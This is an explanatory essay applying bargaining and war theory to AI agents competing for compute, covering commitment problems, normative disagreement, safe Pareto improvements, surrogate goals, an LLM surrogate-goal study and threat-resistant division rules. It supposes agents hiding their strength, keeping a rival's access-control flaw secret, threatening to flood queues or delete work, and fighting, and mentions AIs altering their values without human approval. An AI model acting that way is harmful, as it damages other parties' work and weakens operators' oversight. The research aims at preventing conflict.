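A signal is more convincing if a weak or unwilling party would lose too much by sending it. States can send such signals by building weapons, moving troops or signing alliances. An AI agent could perhaps spend hours on a demonstration that a weaker agent couldn't match. But some of the most convincing signals work because they create a real risk of war, so they can make conflict more likely.

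A strong party may also have reason to hide its strength. Before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew more about its own recently reformed army. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them about these advantages, and explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan. An agent that knows of a flaw in a rival's access controls would face the same problem, since revealing the flaw would allow the rival to fix it.

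### How a low offer leads to conflict

When A doesn't know how strong B is, it has to choose between a generous offer that B will certainly accept and a lower one that B might reject. Powell's 2006 paper describes this trade-off as the usual way that hidden information leads to war.

Suppose B's chance of winning a fight is either 0.5 (strong) or 0.1 (weak), and A can make only one offer. A strong B would accept at least 300 hours, and a weak B at least 60. If A offers 300, it keeps 700 for certain. If A offers 60, it keeps 940 when B is weak, but when B is strong they fight and A can expect only 300.

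If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B is strong, the low offer is worth 780 hours on average, compared with 700 for the safe one. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 25% risk of conflict. It would make the safe offer only if it thought the chance that B was strong was above 37.5%. A fight destroys 400 hours that the agents could have shared, even though neither makes a mistake.

Applying a rule honestly to a wrong estimate can have the same result. If the estimate gives a strong B a 0.1 chance of winning, the proportional power rule gives B 100 hours and Nash bargaining gives it 260. B can expect 300 hours from a fight, so it would reject both. Nash bargaining tolerates larger errors in this case, because it gives B enough as long as the estimate is at least 0.17, while the proportional power rule needs an estimate of at least 0.3. An equal split doesn't depend on the estimate.

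Both agents could also be too optimistic. If each believes it has a 90% chance of winning, each demands at least 540 hours, and no division satisfies both. Fearon argues that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate. Parties with the same information could still disagree if the situation is too complicated for them to analyse correctly, but he treats that as a limit on their rationality. Such disagreement seems a realistic possibility for current AI agents.

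### When power is about to shift

Hidden information is a less convincing explanation for long conflicts. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve well. They may keep fighting because neither can trust the other to honor an agreement. Fearon calls this a commitment problem, which can arise even when both sides know everything about each other.

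Suppose A and B are dividing the cluster for ten days. B has an even chance of winning a fight today, but A will receive an upgrade tonight that cuts B's chance to 0.1. The winner of a fight gets the cluster for all the remaining days, but the fight destroys 40% of each day's hours, leaving 600. If B fights today, it can expect 0.5 × 600 × 10 = 3,000 hours.

An equal split for all ten days would give each agent 5,000 hours, and both prefer that to fighting today. But from tomorrow, A could expect 540 hours a day from a fight, more than the 500 it promised to accept, so B can't rely on A's promise.

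A could try to compensate B in advance by giving it all of today's supply. Whether this is enough depends on what B expects to get on the other nine days.

| Division from tomorrow | B's hours per day | B's total, including all of today's hours | Better for B than fighting today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A demands as much as B will accept | 60 | 1,540 | No |
| Proportional power rule | 100 | 1,900 | No |
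| Nash bargaining over conflict payoffs | 260 | 3,340 | Yes |
| The most A could give B without preferring to fight | 460 | 5,140 | Yes |

Under the proportional power rule, B fights today even though A is willing to give up everything it can offer now. Under Nash bargaining, the agents can avoid a fight, but only if A gives B at least 660 hours today. If A insisted on also dividing today's hours equally, B would get only 2,840 in total and would prefer to fight. A should be willing to give B the 660 hours, since it would still end up with about 7,000, compared with 3,000 from a fight.

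As Fearon stresses, a declining party fights because of the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger. B fears that peace, rather than an attack by A tomorrow. So the rule they expect to use tomorrow affects whether they fight today. B needs about 222 hours a day from tomorrow to make peace worthwhile, and A could give it up to 460. The proportional power rule therefore causes a conflict that a more generous rule would have prevented, as long as A resisted the temptation to abandon the generous rule after becoming stronger.

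Some shifts are too large for any rule to solve. Powell's 2006 paper shows that if the parties care enough about the future, conflict is certain when

Δ(1 − δ) > δ

where Δ is the increase in the rising party's chance of winning. The left side is what the other party loses by waiting, and the right side is what peace saves. In the example, Δ is 0.4 and δ is also 0.4, so the condition doesn't hold and a deal is possible. If a fight destroyed only 10% of the hours, B could expect 4,500 from fighting today. From tomorrow, A could get 810 hours a day by fighting, so it could credibly leave B no more than 190. Even with all of today's hours, B would get only 2,710 from peace.

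A could avoid the problem by limiting its growth. Fearon points out that a rising state may have reason to give away some of its new strength, and he interprets the old European practice of territorial compensation this way. A could offer to share the upgrade with B or delay it, but this would help only if B could check that A had done so.

### Moving first, and resources that bring power

An advantage to attacking first creates a similar problem. Suppose A and B are equally strong, but whichever attacks first has a 90% chance of winning. Each could expect 540 hours from a surprise attack, so no division of 1,000 hours gives both a reason not to attack. In the running example, this happens when attacking first raises an agent's chance of winning from 50% to above 83%.

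Fearon compares states facing a first-strike advantage to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the loser may not survive to retaliate. He doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused wars by itself, since European states had lived in peace before 1914 with the same military technology. He thinks it more often makes other problems worse by narrowing the range of deals that hold.

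A similar problem arises when the contested resource is a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Fearon suggests that this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Compute could create the same problem if an agent can use extra compute hours to run more copies of itself or find weaknesses in a rival's systems.

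A concession that strengthens a rival does not always lead to war. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which small transfers of territory cause only small changes in power, so the weaker side makes a series of concessions and the two never fight. Fighting can occur if one transfer causes a sudden jump in power. When war destroys a fixed fraction of the resource, Powell finds that only a large jump guarantees a fight. If that fraction is 0.4, the jump would have to raise an agent's chance of winning by about two thirds. A few extra GPU-hours are unlikely to do that, but control of the scheduler might.

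### Tasks that only one agent can have

If two agents want the same indivisible task, there may be no compromise that both prefer to fighting. Suppose the task is worth 1,000 to either agent, the two agents are equally strong, and a fight would reduce the task's value to 600. Each can expect 300 from fighting but gets nothing by letting the other have the task.

Fearon accepts that indivisibility could in principle cause a war but doubts that it often does, because the parties can usually pay one another, link the dispute to other issues, take turns or draw lots. He cites evidence that Mafia bosses used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families and so avoided costly wars. When states can't find such a compromise, he thinks the cause is usually domestic politics. Before the Franco-Prussian war, for example, nobody would have accepted two rival princes taking turns on the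 Spanish throne.

Powell (2006) goes further and argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. A fight is in effect a lottery with added losses, and the agents could always avoid those losses by drawing lots with the same odds. A coin toss for the task would be worth 500 to each agent, compared with 300 from fighting.

The rules give different odds when the agents are unequal. If A would win a fight with probability 0.8, the proportional power rule gives A an 80% chance of getting the task, and Nash bargaining gives it 68%. Both agents prefer either lottery to a fight.

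An agent that loses the draw gets nothing, but it could still expect 300 from a fight if the agents are equally strong. It therefore has a reason to reject the result, however fair the draw was. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a trial only if the loser can't go to court afterwards.

The agents could make the result self-enforcing by having the winner pay the loser at least 300, if they have something to pay with. They could also take turns when similar tasks come up regularly. An agent that has just lost a task would then have a reason to wait, because it could lose the next one by fighting. For a single valuable task, they would probably need a system that assigns it automatically and prevents the loser from interfering.

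### Which assumptions fit AI agents?

Fearon and Powell developed these theories to explain wars between states. The online textbook AI Safety Book lists the same causes of conflict for AI agents: power shifts, hidden information and indivisible issues. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states competing over AI, rather than to AI agents, and argues that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI. Neither source tests whether AI agents behave as the theory predicts, so the following points are only about how well its assumptions might fit.

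Large and sudden power shifts seem more likely between AI agents than between states. An army takes years to build, but an agent's owner could replace its model or give it more hardware overnight. But many agents have short jobs. If B needed the cluster only for today, tomorrow's upgrade wouldn't matter to it, and it would accept an equal split rather than fight for an expected 300 hours.

Inspectable code could help with both hidden strength and broken promises. Suppose A gives B all of today's hours, and B can confirm from A's code that B will also get more than about 222 hours a day after the upgrade. B would then have no reason to fight today. This promise would also be better for A than fighting, since A would prefer peace even if it left B as much as 460 hours a day. But B would also have to know that A is running this code and that A's owner can't change it tomorrow.

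Reading the code of an agent built on a large neural network may reveal little about how it will act. An agent may also refuse an inspection for the same reason Japan kept its plans secret.

Copying can make fights more or less likely. An agent that can turn compute into more copies of itself can gain strength quickly, which makes power shifts more likely. But backup copies make it harder to eliminate an agent permanently. If the loser can return the next day, a fight no longer settles the remaining days, so there is less to gain from attacking early. Agents could perhaps also estimate p without fighting by using copies to run a simulated contest, if both trusted the simulation.

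The theory also assumes that whoever decides to fight suffers the resulting harm. Fearon sets aside wars in which leaders enjoy the benefits while others suffer the harm. This could be a serious omission for AI agents. If A's instructions reward it only for finishing its own jobs, the damage it does to hardware or other agents' jobs may not deter it from fighting.

Fearon and Powell both trace commitment problems to the lack of an authority that can enforce agreements between states. Agents on a single cluster usually have such an authority, because the operator can hold A to today's division after its upgrade. Agents that belong to different companies and meet over the internet may have no such authority.

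## What happens when agents follow different rules?

Two agents can fight even when both know each other's strength and no shift in power is coming, because they may disagree about which rule to use. The calculations for A and B in this section are also illustrative.

Suppose A has an 80% chance of winning a fight over the 1,000 GPU-hours. A follows the proportional power rule and claims 800 hours. B follows Nash bargaining with conflict as the fallback, so it claims 320 hours and leaves 680 for A. Together they claim 1,120 hours, 120 more than the cluster has. If neither backs down, they fight, and A can expect 480 hours and B 120. Each would get more if both followed the same rule, whichever of the two it was.

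If the agents swapped rules, A would claim 680 hours and B would claim 200, so their claims would be compatible and 120 hours would be left over. Their claims clash only because each agent follows the rule that favours it. Agents probably follow favourable rules more often than unfavourable ones, since owners have a reason to choose them.

### Learning agents with different ideas of fairness

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment that produced this kind of failure. The researchers trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies each built their own negotiating agent. "Normative disagreement" is their term for a situation in which agents use different principles to choose among deals that would benefit them both.

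A simple example is a version of the game Bach or Stravinsky. If both players choose Bach, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each, and if they choose differently, they get nothing. Maximising the total payoff favours Bach, while maximising the worse-off player's payoff favours Stravinsky. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the payoffs, which favours a coin toss between the two outcomes and gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average. Each rule is reasonable, but players who follow different ones can both end up with nothing.

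In a more complex game, two agents move around a grid and collect coins. They must reach one type of coin together to collect it, and these shared coins benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can also collect some coins alone. The total payoff is highest if they always go for the shared coins, but a standard that also penalises inequality lets the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin for itself.

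The agents played a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned to cooperate by its own standard and to punish the other agent when it seemed to stop cooperating. In the table, a score of 1 means the best possible result by at least one of the two standards, and 0 means cooperation failed.

| First agent's standard | Second agent maximises the total | Second agent penalises inequality | Second agent accepts either |
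|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two pairings with different standards scored 0.12 and 0.92. The low score probably arose because agents sometimes mistook the other agent's attempts at equality for a refusal to cooperate and punished them. The high score may resemble the case where A and B swap rules, since the game favours one position and each agent's standard could then have favoured the other agent.

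Agents can also develop incompatible standards that no one programmed into them. Stastny and colleagues tested a second algorithm that had no explicit standard of fairness. In the Bach or Stravinsky game, it learned different efficient outcomes in different training runs, so agents from separate runs often failed to coordinate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has only one obvious way to cooperate, agents from separate runs cooperated reliably.

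The agents in the table that accept either standard partly solve this problem. When such an agent notices that the other agent is following a different but acceptable standard, it picks again at random from the standards it accepts, rather than punishing the other agent. Making one agent flexible raised the lowest score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible.

But a stubborn agent can exploit a flexible one. If A accepts only the proportional power rule and B accepts either rule, B always ends up with 200 hours. So owners have some reason to make their agents stubborn, although two stubborn agents may fight.

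These agents were small neural networks that knew each other's payoffs, so their scores are weak evidence of how often language-model agents would clash. Later research has looked more at how commitments lead to incompatible demands and at remedies that don't require agents to share a standard of fairness.

### Committing without knowing the other's demand

In DiGiovanni's 2026 model from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, agents bargain in two phases. In the first, each agent chooses a program, a procedure for making demands and for deciding what to do if talks fail. In the second, each agent knows the other's program, and the programs determine whether the agents reach a deal.

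A program can respond to the other agent's program. For example, an agent could demand the whole resource if it can prove that the other will eventually give in, and otherwise insist on at least half. Before settling on a program, an agent can:

- commit to limits on what its program will do, such as never accepting less than half
- open or close channels through which it would learn about the other's commitments
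- prepare, for example by thinking more or by developing better ways to make commitments.

Agents with such abilities can still clash. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both might commit before learning that the other has done so too.

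Each agent could instead promise to lower its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible. But an agent that is known to back down gives its rival a reason to demand more. For the same reason, an agent might avoid learning about its rival's commitments. If agent A can't see what agent B has committed to, B can't gain by committing first to influence A. The danger is that B may also avoid learning about A's commitments.

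Suppose A must decide whether to lock in a claim of 800 hours without knowing whether B has locked in 320. If B has, they fight and A can expect 480 hours. If B hasn't, B will give in and A gets 800. A could instead settle for a guaranteed 680. A should lock in 800 if it thinks there is less than a 37.5% chance that B has locked in its claim. By the same reasoning, B should lock in 320 instead of settling for 200 if it thinks there is less than a 60% chance that A has locked in 800.

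If A puts the chance at 30% and B puts it at 50%, both lock in their claims and fight. Each makes the best choice given its beliefs, but those beliefs don't match what the other agent does.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. This outcome is not one, because A would have done better to settle for 680 hours, and B would have done better to settle for 200. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AI agents will reach an equilibrium, because they may have to commit while still uncertain about each other's strategies.

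The Nash bargaining solution is a particular division, while a Nash equilibrium only requires that no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. If A claims 800 hours and B claims 200, neither can gain by claiming more or less, so this is an equilibrium. Claims of 680 and 320 are also an equilibrium, but only this second pair matches the Nash bargaining solution. Even if both agents expect to reach an equilibrium, they still need to know which one.

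DiGiovanni's model probably fits a single high-stakes negotiation better than a daily dispute over a cluster. In a daily dispute, A and B could learn from yesterday's fight and change their claims, whereas an agent's behaviour in small disputes may not reveal what it will commit to in a large one. The model leaves out reputation and hidden information and assumes that all commitments are fully credible. It shows how agents could fight under those conditions, but not how often they would.

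### Refusing some excessive demands

When A demands 800 hours, B does better by accepting 200 than by fighting for an expected 120. But if A knows that B will always accept, it has no reason to ask for less. B could discourage the demand by sometimes refusing it.

Suppose B accepts with probability q and they fight if it refuses. A can then expect

800q + 480(1 − q)

hours. This equals 680, the share that B considers fair, when q is 0.625. If B accepts with a probability just under 0.625, A can expect slightly less than 680 hours from demanding 800, so it does better by asking for 680. More generally, if x is the demand, f is the claimant's fair share in the other agent's view, and c is what the claimant expects from a fight, the probability of accepting must be below

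(f − c)/(x − c)

B should therefore refuse larger demands more often. The table shows the results when B's probability of accepting is set at this limit, so that A's expected share is 680 hours whatever it demands.

| A's demand | B's chance of accepting | Hours B can expect | Average hours destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 91% | 284 | 36 |
| 800 | 62.5% | 170 | 150 |
| 850 | 54% | 136 | 184 |

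If A keeps demanding 800 hours, the agents fight 37.5% of the time and destroy an average of 150 hours. B gets 30 hours less on average than if it always accepted. If A responds to B's policy by lowering its demand to 680, B gets 320 hours, so B gains on average as long as the chance of this response is above 20%.

This policy, like other threats that an agent would regret carrying out, works only if B commits to it in advance, here through a random choice that it can't override. B also has to know A's strength. If A could actually expect 540 hours from a fight, it would average about 702 hours by demanding 800, so it would still have a reason to overreach.

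The approach follows a principle from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Under this principle, an agent should accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. In Yudkowsky's example, two players get 12 each if they cooperate fully and 8 each if they don't cooperate at all. A player that thinks 12 each is fair should refuse a deal that gives it 9 and the other player 14. But it can accept 10 for itself and 11 for the other player, who then gains nothing by asking for more than 12. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises the principle by giving each player its own set of outcomes that it does not consider exploitative.

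A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggests giving each player what the other considers to be its fair share. A would get 680 hours and B 200, and 120 would go unused. A gets the same as under random refusal, and B gets 30 hours more on average. But A would get 680 however much it claimed, so it could exaggerate without losing any hours. By claiming 850, it could cut B's share to 150. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by slightly reducing a player's payoff whenever it asks for more.

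It's hard to improve on 680 and 200 without making one agent exploitable. Stastny and colleagues show that if the strategies under each standard form an equilibrium, an agent in a mismatched pair can't get more than the lower of its payoffs under the two standards. If A could get more than 680 hours from a B that insists on Nash bargaining, A would have no reason to follow Nash bargaining with B.

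Refusal works equally well for an agent with a different idea of fairness, so it lets agents defend a standard but doesn't help them agree on one. If A thinks that B deserves only 200 hours, A can make B's claim of 320 unprofitable too by accepting it with a probability just under 40%.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement leaves the agents' demands unchanged but reduces the harm if those demands clash. DiGiovanni informally defines it as a change to how agents bargain that makes them all better off, regardless of their original strategies. Formally, a transformation f that turns the agents' programs p into new programs f(p) is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in some set of possible programs, each agent's payoff is at least as high under f(p) as under p.

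Suppose A and B agree to settle incompatible claims with a simulated fight, which A wins 80% of the time. The winner takes all 1,000 hours. A can then expect 800 hours and B 200, compared with 480 and 120 from a real fight, and neither agent has to accept the other's idea of fairness.

The problem is that A would no longer have a reason to settle for 680 hours. If A would have settled to avoid a real fight, B loses 120 hours on average by agreeing to the simulation. A smaller prize reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If the simulated winner gets 800 hours, A can expect 640 from the simulation, so it would still prefer a certain 680. But A would now risk claiming 800 if it thought there was less than a 75% chance that B had locked in its claim, up from 37.5% with a real fight.

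DiGiovanni argues that other agents will take part only if doing so does not lead to higher demands, and is still working out exactly what this requires. One candidate condition is that an agent demands the same as it would if the other had not taken part. A stricter one is that it demands the same as it would if it had known in advance that the other would not take part. An agent that always demands 60% could meet the first condition but fail the second, if it would have chosen to demand only 50% without the prospect of a safer fallback.

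Agents could also disagree about which safe Pareto improvement to use, and this would recreate the original bargaining problem. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies agents whose programs can read each other and renegotiate. A renegotiating program makes its usual demand, but if this leads to conflict with another such program, it proposes a less harmful outcome.

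According to DiGiovanni, the 2024 paper gives conditions under which each agent prefers to renegotiate, and under which no agent does worse than if it had fully given in to the other's demands. If the cluster can only be divided 800–200 or 680–320, this guarantees A at least 680 hours and B at least 200. The guarantee is weaker when agents can demand everything, because giving in could then mean getting nothing. In that case the guarantee would not help A and B, since both can expect more than nothing from a conflict. The guarantee matters most when a conflict would be worse than surrender.

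The results also assume that the agents commit independently and can verify exactly how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments. An agent must also not expect that its willingness to renegotiate will make agents that refuse to take part bargain harder against it. It isn't clear that AI agents would meet these conditions.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement for threats that harm only what the target cares about. The target's owner gives the target an extra goal that the owner doesn't otherwise care about, so that other agents can threaten this goal instead.

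In the earlier example, A threatens to flood the queue, which would make A lose 50 hours and B lose 80. B's owner could make B care as much about A wasting 50 of its own hours, without affecting the queue, as B cares about the flood. If A threatens to waste the hours instead, B is as likely to give in as before. But if B refuses and A carries out the threat, A still loses 50 hours and B loses none.

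A has the same chance of getting what it wants with either threat, so it is no worse off making the harmless one, but it has no reason to prefer it. DiGiovanni suggests making the threatened agent care slightly more about the surrogate goal, so that a threat that takes slightly fewer resources is just as effective.

A surrogate goal helps B when bargaining fails and A carries out its threat. It does not protect B from extortion. B still gives up hours as often as before, so under variable-threat bargaining the division would stay the same.

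A must also believe that B really cares about the surrogate goal. If B's owner realises that failed negotiations have become harmless and makes B more stubborn, A has reason to ignore the surrogate goal and threaten the queue. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may therefore work only if owners adopt them before making other commitments about bargaining.

Developers could also rule out surrogate goals by accident. For example, they might forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, which seems like a sensible safety measure. In DiGiovanni's example, a war between AIs has wiped out humanity, so nobody is left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but thinks the risk that early commitments will prevent this is large enough to justify working on the problem now.

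### Testing surrogate goals in language models

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could adopt a surrogate goal, in this case preventing a threatener from burning its own money.

The 101 scenarios were written with the help of GPT-4 and checked by hand. In one, a fraudulent company wants a restaurant owner to pay for a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The model must decide whether the target should give in.

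The aim was for a model with the surrogate goal to give in to the money-burning threat exactly as often as the original model gave in to the ordinary threat. The researchers compared three main approaches:

- Prompting: they explained surrogate goals to the model, gave examples of different kinds of threat and told it to treat burning money like an ordinary threat.
- Fine-tuning: they trained GPT-3.5 further on 69 of the scenarios, so that it would respond to money-burning threats as it did to ordinary ones, and tested it on the other 32.
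- A three-step method: one prompt asked the model whether the text contained a threat to burn money. If it did, a second prompt asked the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A third prompt then asked for a decision without mentioning surrogate goals.

They also tried a version of the three-step method in which they trained the model to do the rewriting.

The researchers collected 20 responses to each scenario to estimate how often a model gave in, then measured the squared difference between the two probabilities of giving in. Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour most closely, the three-step method was nearly as close, and prompting did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models they tested. But GPT-3.5 often refused to rewrite threats, so the three-step method gave usable results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

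Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, and neither made models more likely to give in to pointless threats. Prompting altered responses to ordinary threats, and its effect on whether models gave in to pointless ones varied between models.

A surrogate goal should also have no effect when nobody is making a threat. For example, an agent shouldn't spend its owner's money trying to stop an art project that burns banknotes. The researchers tested this with 1,216 situations in which a model could prevent money from burning but faced no threat.

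| Method | Approximate change in the model's choices |
|---|---|
| Three-step method | 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with step-by-step reasoning | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | 9% |
| Prompting, without step-by-step reasoning | More than 10% |

Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method because it had the fewest side effects overall. If the first step finds no threat to burn money, the model receives the original text and answers as usual.

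Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on the models' scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Prompting greatly lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because it refused more questions. Prompting didn't lower GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often on a separate set of questions about the models' attitudes.

In preliminary experiments, before the researchers added a surrogate goal, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers suggest this is because the models learned from text in which almost every threat has a point, even if it isn't obvious. In such text, if someone threatens to bake nine very salty loaves of bread, the target probably has some reason to care.

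Giving in to harmless threats would be a serious weakness in an agent that bargains over compute. A rival could use such threats to gain hours that neither Nash bargaining nor the proportional power rule would justify giving it. Some other models seemed never to give in to any threat. The researchers therefore wrote detailed instructions that told the models to ignore ineffective threats and give in to highly effective ones. The main results describe models following those instructions, so they don't show how the models would respond to threats without the instructions.

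The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The study also did not test bargaining between agents. Each model read about a threat and chose whether to give in, but no other agent decided what to threaten or how much to demand, so the results can't show whether a threatener would believe in a surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

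## Can threats be kept out of the division?

Surrogate goals reduce the harm when an agent carries out a threat, but the agent can still get a larger share by making one. Two other approaches are meant to prevent that. One changes the rule so that threats have less effect on the division. The other guarantees each agent part of the resource, which leaves less to bargain over. The calculations for A and B are again illustrative.

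### Fallbacks that agents would choose anyway

In variable-threat bargaining, an agent may choose a fallback action because it hurts the other agent. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* suggests using a correlated equilibrium as the fallback instead. In a correlated equilibrium, the agents have a joint plan, often based on a shared random signal, and no agent can gain by deviating while the others follow it. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees red has no reason to go, because drivers on the other road have a green light.

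The agents then split the surplus over this fallback equally. In the earlier example, if A carried out its threat to flood the queue, A would lose 50 hours and B 80, and the threat raised A's share from 600 hours to 615. Flooding can't be part of a correlated equilibrium, because A would always do better by not flooding the queue, so A's share stays at 600 hours.

The first difficulty is that there are usually many correlated equilibria. Suppose that without a deal, A and B each run either a heavy or a light load on the cluster. If only one runs a heavy load, it gets 600 hours and the other gets 200. Two light loads get 400 hours each, and two heavy loads crash the cluster. "A heavy, B light" is an equilibrium, and so are the reverse and any lottery between the two. A deal adds 200 hours to any of these fallbacks, split equally, so A could end up with between 300 and 700 hours depending on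 the fallback. Diffractor has no general way to choose one, though a coin toss seems natural when the agents are in identical positions. The agents might have to bargain over the fallback first.

The second difficulty arises with three or more agents. If A breaks with B and C, those two might coordinate against A, or they might compete with each other as well. A's fallback differs between the two cases, and each case can again have many equilibria.

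Another objection, mentioned earlier, is that an agent able to commit in advance might carry out the harsher threat. Diffractor argues that if negotiations sometimes fail, such an agent will wish it had chosen a milder fallback. That depends on how often they fail. By threatening to flood the queue, A gains 15 hours when talks succeed and loses 50 when they fail, so the threat benefits A on average if talks fail less than about 23% of the time.

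People sometimes carry out threats even when doing so harms them. In an experiment reported in *Credible Threats* (2025), communicating threats led to more costly punishment and deterred other players from exploiting the situation. An AI agent that can bind itself with code might be even more likely to carry out its threats.

One reply to Diffractor's post suggests that the fallback should be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. The operator of a cluster could estimate this from past breakdowns. But there would be no breakdowns to learn from if the agents had always agreed, and agents that expected the operator to use this record would have a reason to fight harder when talks fail.

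### When one agent can only pay

Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which also deals with many threats that the threatener loses nothing by carrying out, such as A's threat to delete B's work. This research was posted on an internet forum, and its proofs have not gone through journal review.

The simplest case has two players who can make payments. Bob can choose between several actions, while Alice's only option is to pay him. In Diffractor's example, Bob's favourite action is worth $41 to him. Alice offers to bring his total to $41.01 if he chooses the action that is best for them together. The other figures in this table are invented to complete the example.

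| Bob's action | Bob's payoff | Alice's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| His favourite | $41 | $10 | $51 |
| Best for the two together | $30 | $40 | $70 |
| A threat | $35 | −$60 | −$25 |

Alice pays Bob $11 (ignoring the extra cent), which leaves him with $41 and her with $29. Under the coco value, Bob could use the threat as his fallback and end up with $82.50, while Alice would lose $12.50. The threat has no effect on the ROSE value because Bob wouldn't choose that action for its own sake.

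A seemingly simpler rule, which uses Bob's favourite action as the fallback and splits the surplus equally, can reward him heavily for a slight taste for hurting Alice. Bob would get $50.50 under this rule. But if the threatening action became worth $41.01 to him, it would become his favourite, and his share would jump to about $85.51. The same change raises his share by only one cent under the ROSE value.

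Diffractor proves that in this simple case the ROSE value is the only division that meets five conditions:

- Neither player gets less than they can guarantee themselves.
- No other plan gives a higher total.
- An action that only duplicates what Bob can already do changes nothing.
- Bob never loses by having more actions.
- A free ability to destroy payoffs doesn't change the division.

The proof starts by limiting Bob to a button that produces the final payoffs, $41 for him and $29 for Alice, and to those of his actions that give Alice at least $29. Bob can then guarantee himself $41, and Alice is certain to get at least $29. These amounts add up to the $70 available, so Bob must get $41 and Alice $29.

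Bob then gains the power to destroy any amount of either payoff, and can use it to imitate his missing actions. By the last condition, gaining this power changes nothing. Pressing the button and destroying $19 of Alice's payoff has the same result as his favourite action, and destroying $6 of his own payoff and $89 of hers has the same result as the threat. Adding the real actions therefore makes no difference.

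Finally, Bob loses the button and the power to destroy. With fewer options he can't get more than $41, but his favourite action still guarantees him that much. Alice gets the remaining $29.

### When both agents can act

If both agents can act, the ROSE value averages over which of them takes the initiative. The first agent commits to an action and offers the other just enough to respond in the way that gives the highest total. Let S₁ be the most that agent 1 can keep by doing this, and S₂ the most that agent 2 can keep. The agent without the initiative then proposes the best joint plan, gives the first agent what it could have kept, and takes the rest of the total, M. Agent 1 therefore gets S₁ if it goes first and M − S₂ if it goes second. The average is

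(M + S₁ − S₂)/2

This has the same form as the variable-threat formula, with what each agent can extract in place of its fallback.

In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors can make $680 together if vendor 1 goes to the beach and vendor 2 to the airport. If vendor 1 takes the initiative, it goes to the beach. Vendor 2 would make $100 by following and only $80 at the airport, so vendor 1 pays it $20 to go to the airport and keeps $580. If vendor 2 takes the initiative, it goes to the beach. Vendor 1 would make $300 by following and $240 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays it $60 to go to the airport and keeps $140. The ROSE value is therefore $560 for vendor 1 and $120 for vendor 2.

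Now suppose vendor 2 gains a free way to destroy $150 of vendor 1's profit wherever it goes. This would move $75 from vendor 1 to vendor 2 under the coco value, but it doesn't change the ROSE value. If vendor 2 destroys the profit while it has the initiative, vendor 1 will settle for $150 less, but the total also falls by $150, so vendor 2 can't keep more than before.

Resisting threats does not necessarily help the weaker agent. Vendor 2 gets $240 under the coco value, twice its ROSE value, even though its fallback there is to go to the beach, which it would do anyway.

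With more than two agents, Diffractor averages over every possible order of initiative. An earlier version treated each group as a single player and could leave an agent with less than it could secure alone. In Diffractor's example, the residents of a house include a bomb, which counts as a player and wants a dollar in return for not exploding. The earlier version paid the bomb too little, so it exploded. The final version guarantees each agent at least what it can secure alone.

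### Threats that still work

Diffractor proves that adding ways to destroy the others' payoffs leaves the ROSE value unchanged, but only if the destruction doesn't depend on what the others do. A conditional threat can still raise the threatener's value. Suppose vendor 2 can sabotage vendor 1's stand, costing vendor 1 $300, but only if vendor 1 goes to the beach. If vendor 2 has the initiative, vendor 1 now goes to the airport without being paid, and vendor 2 keeps $200 instead of $140. The threat raises vendor 2's ROSE value by $30 and its coco value by $80.

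The reward for such threats depends on what the threatener can get from them, not on how much harm they would do. Diffractor accepts that the ROSE value is not immune to threats. If both agents perfected conditional threats, the result would approach a coin toss to decide which agent gets its way completely.

In a later comment, Diffractor reported finding a different solution that provably avoided the problem of conditional threats but still needed a lot of work. The newer posts listed on Diffractor's page in December 2024 are about other topics.

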